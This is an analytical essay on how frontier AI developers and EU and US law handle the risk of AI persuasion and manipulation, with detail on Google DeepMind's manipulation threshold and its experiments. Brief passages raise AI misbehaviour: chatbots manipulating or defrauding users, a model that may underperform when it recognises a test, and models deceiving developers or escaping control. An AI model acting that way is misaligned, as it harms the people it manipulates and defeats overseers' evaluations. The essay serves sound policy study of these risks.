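Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months with its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, so these reports are the natural place to justify leaving persuasion out. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August 2026 report introduces three threat models: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyber risks are not among the core threat models. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. Anthropic could make the same argument about persuasion, and would face the same objection.

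The August report also shows why it matters whether the policy covers a risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in the report that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. The policy requires Anthropic to report notable departures from the safeguards it has described for catastrophic risks. If its monitoring for influence operations failed for eleven months, the policy would not clearly require it to tell anyone.

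### What the Usage Policy covers

Anthropic has no capability threshold for persuasion, so it relies on its Usage Policy to deal with people who misuse its models for that purpose. In version 2.2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic said the Usage Policy bans, among other things, using its models to spread misinformation, incite violence or hateful behaviour, or "engage in fraudulent or abusive practices". In version 3.4, it refers to the Usage Policy without listing the banned uses.

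The 2025 summary does not mention elections or influence operations, but its general bans would cover many such operations. A campaign that gives voters the wrong polling date is spreading misinformation. One that writes letters in the names of invented residents would probably count as fraudulent or abusive. The hardest case is a campaign that uses true claims and real names but tailors each message to the reader's fears. Whether it breaks a rule depends on what the company counts as abusive.

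Version 2.2 also made enforcing a usage policy one of the basic safeguards for every Anthropic model. The usage policy had to restrict, at a minimum, content that could threaten humanity's existence or cause direct and severe harm to individuals. Anthropic could therefore have weakened its rules on misinformation without breaking its scaling policy. It has not necessarily done so, and it publishes threat reports about some of the misuse it finds, but its only commitment to police persuasion is in the Usage Policy.

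### How this differs from OpenAI's position

OpenAI says it excludes persuasion because persuasion does not fit the criteria for a Tracked Category. Anthropic said it did not understand persuasion well enough to commit to anything. These reasons are independent, since a company could understand persuasion perfectly and still conclude that it falls short of severe harm, or suspect that it is catastrophic without knowing how to write a threshold for it.

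Critics therefore have to answer the two companies differently. Critics of OpenAI can describe a route from persuasion to mass casualties or enormous losses, and propose a test for it. In 2025, critics of Anthropic could instead have accepted that the risk was poorly understood and asked what the company was doing to understand it better. Research could in principle make Anthropic's reason obsolete, while OpenAI's exclusion could last as long as its criteria do.

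The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI has narrowed since February 2026. Anthropic no longer says in its policy that it is waiting, and it now leaves "other concerns" to usage rules and research, much as OpenAI does. Unlike OpenAI, which dropped an existing persuasion threshold, Anthropic never had one.

### What would end the wait

Waiting for better evidence is reasonable if Anthropic knows roughly what that evidence would be. Anthropic did not name a finding, a test or a date in the footnote. In Version 2.2, however, it defines a threshold as a level of ability that meaningfully increases risk under existing safeguards and requires stronger ones. This suggests that, for persuasion, Anthropic would need evidence that a more persuasive model makes serious harm more likely, and some idea of which safeguards would help.

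A trial might provide the first part, for example by showing that a model can get volunteers to act against their own interests far more often than professional fraudsters can. Anthropic could have said in advance that such a result would put persuasion on the same list as cyber operations. Without that statement, it could respond to any new study by saying the capability was still not understood well enough.

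Anthropic had one occasion to reconsider, in May 2025, when it activated stricter safeguards for some models, mainly because of chemical and biological weapons. Since March 2025 it had promised to re-examine its whole list of thresholds whenever it made such a change. The next version of the policy came out nine months later, without the footnote. The timing of the review depended on progress in other areas, so even a striking result about persuasion would not have triggered it.

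Anthropic also handled uncertainty differently in biology. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but made no commitment when it was uncertain about persuasion. This difference has a reasonable defence. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen affects few legitimate users, whereas a filter against persuasive writing would have to distinguish a propagandist's column from an ordinary journalist's. Until someone knows how to do that, a precautionary safeguard could seriously damage ordinary political speech.

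This is a good argument against imposing safeguards too early, but it does not justify making no commitment to research. For automated AI research, Anthropic had already set an early checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and promised to publish an update and begin fuller testing once a model reached it. It could have set a similar checkpoint for persuasion without deciding the final threshold. In 2023 Anthropic used the phrase "building the airplane while flying it" to acknowledge that it would have to act on parts of its policy before it could specify the rest.

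The wait could also never end. Anthropic found that laboratory studies in biology took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A study that followed voters through a six-month campaign would have the same problem, and critics could dismiss its results because the model was outdated. To avoid waiting forever, Anthropic would have to decide in advance how much evidence from older models is enough to act on, and no version of its policy does this for persuasion.

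## Google DeepMind's case for a harmful manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind agrees with Anthropic that researchers know little about the risk of severe harm from manipulation, but it set a threshold anyway. It calls the research "nascent" in the part of its framework that contains the threshold, and warns that it may change the threshold substantially.

The first two versions of the framework had no threshold for manipulation. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Flynn, King and Dragan announced one with version 3.0 and described it as applying the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. They did not suggest that any existing model was close to it. Google DeepMind sets CCLs in areas where, based on early research, it thinks future models are most likely to cause severe harm. It can therefore add one before it has good tests, whereas OpenAI's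 criteria for a Tracked Category require tests that closely track the harm.

### The wording of the threshold

Versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) of Google DeepMind's framework use the same wording for the threshold. A model reaches "Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)" if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" and doing so would be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The change must occur "in identified high stakes contexts" and "over the course of interactions with the model". The company defines few of these terms, so readers have to infer most of their meaning from the rest of the framework and from the tests.

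"Systematically" presumably means that the model can reliably change people's beliefs and behaviour, so talking one user into a bad investment would not be enough. The model has to change both, and making a patient doubt a vaccine would not count if the patient still took it.

Google DeepMind does not list the high-stakes contexts in its framework. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company concentrated on the high-risk areas its own experts "judged to be least remote", but does not list those either. The company's published experiments cover public policy, finance and health.

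The phrase about interactions with the model greatly narrows the threshold. The threshold clearly covers a scammer's chatbot that befriends pensioners over several weeks and then asks for money. It probably does not cover the consultancy that posts comments in the names of invented voters, because the people who read those comments never talk to the model. Google DeepMind's threshold therefore leaves out much of what OpenAI's misuse investigators look for, and neither company's main tool can fully replace the other's.

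"Additional" harm means additional to what people could do without any generative AI. A model could therefore reach the threshold even if it were no more manipulative than its competitors. Because the harm only has to be "expected", Google DeepMind can count a small chance of a very large harm. Unlike OpenAI, it puts no figure on "severe".

The threshold covers only misuse, which Google DeepMind defines as threat actors using a released or stolen model to cause harm. It does not apply if a chatbot manipulates its users without being told to.

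The manipulation threshold is not optional, even though it is labeled "exploratory." Version 3.0 also had exploratory CCLs for misalignment. Google DeepMind called those illustrative and exempted them from its rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it did not exempt the manipulation CCL. In version 3.1, the manipulation CCL is the only one still labeled exploratory.

### What reaching it would require

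Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It assesses later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the original decision.

The first warning is the alert threshold just below the CCL. If a model reaches it, internal experts, and external ones where needed, judge how close the model is to the CCL, and the company draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but under version 3.1 it can instead include moving the alert threshold if the experts conclude that the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant. Version 3.0 mentioned only extra assessments for that situation.

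If the model reaches the CCL itself, the company has to develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case. For the scammer's chatbot, the safety case might show that the model refuses instructions to befriend and defraud people, that testers rarely got around the refusals, and that monitoring quickly found the accounts of those who did. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the company releases the model. Google DeepMind can keep developing the model and using it internally in the meantime, whereas OpenAI's Critical level can halt development.

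For each CCL, the company also recommends how strongly developers should protect a model from theft, using a scale based on work by RAND, a research organisation. Version 3.0 recommended level 2 for manipulation. Version 3.1 raised this to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for example through background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google DeepMind made the same change for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends levels 3 and 4 for its AI research CCLs.

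Google DeepMind does not recommend stricter security against the theft of a manipulative model, because it expects the harm to develop at a "lower velocity" and thinks society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. For example, if criminals used a stolen model for fraud, banks could warn their customers while the fraud was still going on. Stricter security would also slow innovation. Under OpenAI's criteria, slow harm could be a reason to leave a risk out of the framework altogether, but Google DeepMind uses it only as a reason for less strict security.

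The argument about social defences is more convincing for public propaganda than for the cases this CCL covers. Journalists can find and rebut a false advertisement, but only the victim, the person running the chatbot and perhaps the model's developer can see a private chatbot conversation. If criminals have stolen the model, the developer can't see it.

Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but not severe. A model at a TCL needs an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case. Google DeepMind set one TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that could evade human oversight. It set none for manipulation or cyberattacks, but says it may add more as its threat modelling develops. A lower tier would be especially useful for manipulation, where many plausible harms are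 serious but not catastrophic, such as a chatbot cheating several thousand pensioners out of part of their savings.

### How Google DeepMind measures manipulation

Google DeepMind distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide freely, which occurs even if the manipulation fails. Outcome harm is what results if it succeeds, such as the loss of money. The company therefore measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it (efficacy). Because the critical capability level (CCL) is about misuse, Google DeepMind relies mainly on efficacy to decide whether a model is close to reaching it.

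*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these tests. The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The public policy experiments had 3,603 participants, the finance experiments had 3,309 and the health experiments had 3,189.

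Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups of roughly equal size:

- The non-AI baseline group read flip cards with short arguments, most of which favoured one side.
- The non-explicit steering group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told the model not to deceive people or invent facts.
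- The explicit steering group talked to a model that had the same kind of goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a safe and a risky fund, then decided whether to ask for professional advice and whether to stake a real-looking bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of the bonus for a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

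Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of an outcome were twice as high after talking to the model as after reading the flip cards, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering. A dagger marks results that are statistically compatible with no effect.

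| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04† / 0.73 |
| View switched to the other side | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79† |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.07† / 1.05† |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16† / 1.02† |

The model had its largest effects in finance. Among people who started out preferring the fund that the model argued against, 65 per cent switched after talking to the explicitly steered model, compared with 35 per cent of those who read the flip cards. The effects on behaviour were smaller. About 62 per cent of the explicitly steered group staked some of their bonus, compared with 52 per cent of the flip-card group. In health, neither version of the model had a clear effect on behaviour, and the non-explicitly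 steered model strengthened people's existing preferences less than the flip cards did.

The odds ratios exaggerate the difference between finance and health, because they also depend on how well the flip cards worked. Among people whose existing preference could be strengthened, the cards strengthened it for 17 per cent in finance and 58 per cent in health. After a conversation with the explicitly steered model, the figures were 49 and 59 per cent. The model therefore did at least as well in health as in finance, but the health cards were far more persuasive than the finance cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may be because the health cards were presented as reviews by members of a focus group. Safety training on health topics may also have made the model less persuasive, since participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable there.

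Results also differed by country, significantly so in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the United Kingdom or the United States. Indian participants were more likely to act on their view in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them came to hold it more strongly. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test in the places and subject areas where people will use the model.

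### Manipulative tactics and their success

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and attacks on an out-group. It found at least one of them in 30.3 per cent of responses from the explicitly steered model and 8.8 per cent from the non-explicitly steered model.

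These figures are rough. The language model that did the searching agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear examples but was right only 57 per cent of the time on a set chosen to include many difficult ones. Human raters also disagreed with each other about the difficult cases.

In public policy, the explicitly steered model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other model, but did not change significantly more beliefs or actions. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people doubt their sources were correlated with more. These correlations don't establish that the tactics caused the difference, since a model may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting.

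Software can easily count manipulative tactics without human volunteers, but a low count does not show that a model has little effect on people. To assess the CCL, Google DeepMind therefore has to keep running experiments with people, which take longer and raise ethical questions. For example, it cannot let a model persuade participants to give up their real savings.

The results also raise doubts about what the efficacy test measures. Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy" because participants may have responded to good arguments as well as to manipulation. The non-explicitly steered model was told not to deceive anyone and used few manipulative tactics, yet it was nearly as effective in policy and finance as the explicitly steered one. Much of the measured effect may therefore be ordinary persuasion. The test is still relevant to misuse, since a scammer may not care which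 of the two works. But a model could do well on it by explaining investments clearly, so a high score would not by itself show that the model was unusually manipulative.

Akbulut and colleagues studied text conversations between one person and one model. They did not test models as tools for writing propaganda, and their experiments, like other short ones, could not capture harm that depends on scale. King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour elsewhere. Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents next, and is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held beliefs.

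### What the Gemini safety reports found

Google DeepMind applied the new CCL to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It ran a smaller version of the experiment with 610 people. Of these, 421 talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and the other 189 saw flashcards. Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards on most measures, but the two models did not differ significantly. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL and that the results "did not near alert thresholds".

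Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user make a decision. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made the model more effective and promised to keep monitoring it. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts, on topics such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses.

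Google DeepMind's report charts results only from participants in the United Kingdom. That looks like a serious limitation, because Indian participants responded so differently in the March 2026 study. The report's text on manipulation also gives no figure for the alert threshold, so readers cannot tell how much more effective a model would have to be to reach it.

In the same report, Gemini 3 Pro did reach the alert threshold for cybersecurity, solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. Google DeepMind then tested the model on 13 more realistic challenges, and it completed none. The company decided that the model was still below the CCL but kept safeguards in place as a precaution. Google DeepMind would need an equally clear second test for manipulation, and it has not published one.

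Google DeepMind released a much longer assessment of its newest flagship model in October 2026, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. In his review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds, but he does not mention manipulation among his main takeaways. As the company described its practice for Gemini 3 Pro, it applies safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL. If manipulation is one of Argon's unresolved thresholds, that practice would call for safeguards under the exploratory CCL.

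Mowshowitz also reports that Argon is much better than earlier models at recognising when someone is testing it, though he is unsure how much this affected the results. This could matter a great deal for manipulation, because a model that recognises a likely test might underperform, and its efficacy would then look lower than it is.

### The benefits of setting a threshold early

The best argument for the CCL is that it requires Google DeepMind, under its framework, to assess each new frontier model for manipulation before general release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both studied persuasion without a threshold, but voluntary research is easy to postpone when a release is urgent or the results might be awkward.

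Repeating the same test on each new model is also more useful than running a single study. Nobody knows exactly how many people a model must be able to sway before it becomes dangerous, but a sudden increase from one model to the next would still be a warning. Google DeepMind could see that Gemini 3 Pro was no more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it ran the same test on both.

The company also published Gemini 3 Pro's results two months after introducing the CCL, and the larger study four months after that. It released the materials so that other researchers could repeat the experiments. The company had already published research on manipulation in 2024, so the CCL is only partly responsible for this work, but the CCL did make that research part of a release decision.

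An early threshold also gives the company time to prepare. The alert threshold is supposed to start work on a manipulation filter before a model can reliably persuade people to hand over their savings. If the company waited until then, it would have to hold back the finished model while it built the filter, and competitors would move ahead.

A high threshold imposes little burden in the meantime. As long as models stay well below it, the CCL does not restrict legitimate writing, and Google DeepMind only has to run the tests. The company also has at least some warning system for extremely manipulative models, which OpenAI gave up when it removed all four of its persuasion levels.

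### Whether the threshold could ever bind

Critics can reply that a threshold this vague may never hold back a model. Google DeepMind chooses the high-stakes contexts, decides what counts as severe harm and sets the alert threshold, but has not published enough detail for outsiders to check any of these decisions. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the Argon report, saying he often could not tell what the scores meant.

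The hardest part is judging the risk of severe harm from an experiment. Suppose a future model triples the odds that people will switch sides in a political debate. To decide whether it has reached the CCL, Google DeepMind would need to estimate who would misuse it, how many people they would reach, how long the effect would last and what damage would follow. The experiment measures none of these things. In finance, Gemini 3 Pro already tripled the odds that people would switch funds, and it is unclear whether an odds ratio of 6 or 10 would have led to a different decision.

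Even if a model reached the CCL, the company could still try to justify releasing it by pointing to a competitor's equally capable but less protected model. This would be easy for persuasion, because several companies' models are already about as persuasive as people. If every developer reasoned this way, each could release a manipulative model because the others had done so.

However, if Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it applies safeguards as though the model had. This rule could lead to earlier safeguards when a threshold is vague than when it is precise. The company followed the rule with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, when it initially could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Further analysis showed that the model had not. After the September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind found that the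 newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold in that area, which it attributed to a better focus on real-world harm. The rule does lead to precautions, but the company can also change the measure.

A capability threshold does not ensure that a model behaves well, either. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT and Claude models had become less likely to try to persuade people on extreme topics, while Gemini models had become more likely to. Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies with a persuasion threshold in its main safety framework. FAR.AI measured how willing models are to attempt persuasion, whereas the CCL concerns how effective they are at it, so the finding does not show that the threshold failed. It does show that a company can improve its models' behaviour without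 a threshold, or neglect that behaviour despite having one.

On balance, the CCL has been useful as a commitment to measure, but not yet as a limit on what Google DeepMind may release. The company could partly fix this without waiting for better science by naming the contexts it has identified, publishing the alert threshold for its existing experiment, and describing one case in which a given result would lead it to expect severe harm. All three might turn out to be wrong, but that is acceptable for a CCL already labelled exploratory.

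At least two other developers assess harmful manipulation under a formal framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers it alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI assesses it under its Frontier Governance Framework, partly because European rules treat harmful manipulation as a separate category.

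## What EU and US law require on manipulation

OpenAI and Anthropic have no persuasion thresholds in their voluntary frameworks, but both promised to assess the risk of harmful manipulation when they signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. California and New York also regulate the most advanced models, but neither state's law has a category for persuasion. Two other EU rules cover manipulation regardless of a model's capabilities.

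| Law | Applies from | What it regulates | Manipulation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for the most advanced models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Models | One of four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Practices | Bans some manipulative techniques | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
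| Digital Services Act | 2023 for the largest services | Online services | Covered through risks to elections and public debate | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | No category | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | No category | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

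### How the Code defines harmful manipulation

The AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has these duties and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

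The safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore cannot exclude manipulation from the risks it assesses, as OpenAI did in its Preparedness Framework.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

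This definition is broader than Google DeepMind's CCL in two ways. It covers changes in belief alone, whereas the CCL also requires a change in behaviour. It also covers people who never talk to the model, so it could include the consultancy that writes to newspapers as two hundred invented residents, if the campaign were large enough. The definition covers important individuals as well as large groups, so a model that talks a single minister into a disastrous decision could also qualify.

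The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk can come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A manipulated election could therefore count as a systemic risk even without deaths or financial losses, whereas it would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### From a risk scenario to a release decision

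Before a company releases a model that can hold long, personal conversations with voters, the Code requires it to write a scenario showing how the model could cause harm. For example, a political party might use the model to pose as thousands of undecided neighbours in the month before an election.

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the chapter's drafters, reproduces the five parts of the analysis that follows. The company gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as research on earlier campaigns. It also evaluates the model, works out how the harm would unfold, estimates the risk, and monitors the model after release. The Code calls for all five parts for each risk, so monitoring does not replace evaluation.

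The evaluations could include experiments like Google DeepMind's, in which volunteers talk to a model and then make a choice. They should also include open-ended testing, which is meant to uncover unexpected behaviour and the limits of what a model can do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). In this example, testers might find that the model is unremarkable in a single debate but very good at remembering a voter's worries and returning to them a week later.

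The company must also decide how much risk it will accept. For the four specified risks, the Code requires it to define tiers based on what models can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Code allows other kinds of criteria only for other risks, and only if tiers would be unsuitable. Manipulation is one of the four, so a signatory in effect has to write a capability threshold for it.

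If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards and reassess the model, and it cannot go ahead until the risk is acceptable. Before putting the model on the EU market, it sends a report on its assessment and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Under the Code, a company writes its own tiers and judges its own results, as it would under a voluntary framework, but a regulator receives its reasoning and can challenge it. Outsiders see less, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

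METR (2025) wrote an example framework for an imaginary signatory, which applies tiers and matching safeguards to manipulation as well as the other three risks. Such a framework can therefore be written, but the hard part is choosing a measurement that predicts harm outside the laboratory.

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission (2025) listed OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in early August 2025. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and IBM also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that covers manipulation. Meta declined to sign, and the major Chinese developers have not signed, according to the wiki page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

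All three companies compared so far have therefore accepted the same duty, but only Google DeepMind later added a manipulation threshold to its main framework, in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks with the Code, described that threshold as exploratory. The threshold may not be measurable in the sense the Code requires, because Google DeepMind has not published the result that would trigger it.

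### OpenAI's manipulation entry has no tiers

OpenAI meets the duty through its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published on 28 May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks, and that the new document applies its relevant parts to specific legal obligations. Manipulation is an exception because the Preparedness Framework does not cover it.

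The governance framework's chapter on risk tiers has a heading for each of the Code's four risks. Under cyber offence, for example, OpenAI describes three tiers and gives examples of each, from explaining publicly known attacks to finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help. Under harmful manipulation, OpenAI writes only a short paragraph, which describes its approach as "exploratory" and says that "this risk tier" may change substantially, without describing a tier.

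Google DeepMind attaches almost the same warnings to its critical capability level (CCL), but OpenAI published its warning without a capability threshold that would trigger safeguards.

The Code calls for an estimate of the severity and probability of harm for every identified risk. OpenAI also acknowledges that it currently makes these estimates only for the other three risks, and is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation.

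OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release is reasonable for influence operations. It is less convincing for a model that is unusually persuasive in private conversation, since a developer can at least partly test for that before release. OpenAI's definition makes this case easy to overlook, because it follows the Code's wording but leaves out beliefs, and its only examples are coordinated campaigns.

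None of this proves that OpenAI is breaking the rules. OpenAI describes the public document as a summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework, which may contain manipulation tiers that only the AI Office has seen. OpenAI could also argue that it meets the AI Act's requirements by other means, since following the Code is not the only way to comply. But the public version does not specify what result would lead OpenAI to hold back a model because of manipulation.

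OpenAI could fill the gap when it reviews the framework, which it promises to do at least once every twelve months. It also promises to write a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it is not following the Code, and to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. OpenAI could still remove manipulation from this document, as it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but it would have to explain why.

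### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic has a similar document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for legal duties that its Responsible Scaling Policy does not cover. On its voluntary commitments page, last updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic lists manipulation among the risks that the framework addresses.

Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of the compliance framework did not list manipulation among the risks. The announcement was about California's SB 53, which does not require companies to assess manipulation. Anthropic may have added manipulation to the framework later to satisfy the EU, or it may have left it out of the announcement because it was irrelevant to SB 53.

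According to the July 2026 page, the compliance framework has a "tiered system for evaluating model capabilities against these risk categories". This suggests that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has tiers for manipulation. The page does not describe the tiers or what Anthropic would do if a model reached one, so it is unclear how demanding they are.

Anthropic runs some relevant tests before release. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it tested whether the model could carry out influence operations autonomously and introduced a set of multi-turn conversations about election integrity. Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses in those conversations than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The election test is useful for checking safeguards because it measures how well the model handles harmful requests, but it does not measure how many voters the model could win over if someone got around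 those safeguards.

The compliance framework weakens the criticism that Anthropic has no formal process for manipulation, but it does not show that Anthropic has changed its mind about the risk. Anthropic describes the scaling policy as its view of what best practice should be, and the compliance framework as its response to regulation. Manipulation appears only in the compliance framework, so Anthropic may be assessing it mainly because the law requires it to.

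### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for advanced models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine companies for breaking the AI Act, but not for departing from the Code, which is voluntary. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

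No fine or formal order over harmful manipulation appears to have followed by early October 2026. It is hard to infer from this whether the AI Office is satisfied, because two months is a short time for a regulator to build a case and much of its contact with companies is confidential. The AI Office could usefully start by asking OpenAI for its manipulation tiers. If OpenAI has none, the Commission would have to decide whether monitoring after release can make up for their absence. That decision would matter to every signatory, because other companies also find persuasion difficult to measure.

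### Catastrophic harm in California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident, and the model has to cause it in one of a few ways:

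- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight
- doing something, again without meaningful oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

Persuasion, including writing propaganda, is not one of the listed ways of causing harm. A campaign that led thousands of people to refuse a vaccine and die would exceed the death threshold many times over, but it would be hard to call it a single incident.

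SB 53 could still cover manipulation in unusual cases. Its definition of theft includes theft by false pretences, so it might cover an AI agent that conned people out of more than $1 billion by itself, provided that the fraud counted as one incident. It probably wouldn't cover the same fraud if a criminal directed the agent closely. The law also requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them, rather than the public, to get around their controls.

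The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. This definition did not mention persuasion either. New York has since amended the act to be much closer to SB 53.

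These definitions help explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance documents can look so uneven. Each company uses one document to comply with laws that have different requirements. A developer operating only in the United States could leave manipulation out of its framework and still comply with both state laws. So far, only the EU requires developers to assess frontier models for manipulation.

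### Article 5 bans a practice

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The model's persuasiveness is not one of the criteria. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

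A chatbot that invents a family emergency to get a pensioner's savings would be a fairly clear case under the ban, because it deceives her into making a payment she would otherwise have refused, and she loses her money. The company that runs the chatbot could break the law even if the underlying model were old and not very capable. The company's lack of intent to manipulate anyone would not necessarily help it, because the ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those built for it.

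The requirement of significant harm makes Article 5 harder to use against political campaigns. An investigator could show that the consultancy invented its two hundred residents, but would struggle to show that the letters changed anyone's vote, or that changing a vote significantly harmed anyone. The ban also doesn't cover ordinary persuasion, and according to the act's introductory text, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself.

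Article 5 of the EU AI Act is closer to a usage policy than to a capability threshold. Applying it doesn't require predicting what a model might do, and it doesn't prohibit systems that are persuasive but honest. Unlike a ban from ChatGPT, it applies no matter which developer's model the offender uses. But an authority has to find the practice and establish its effects, which may not happen until long after victims have lost their money.

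### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

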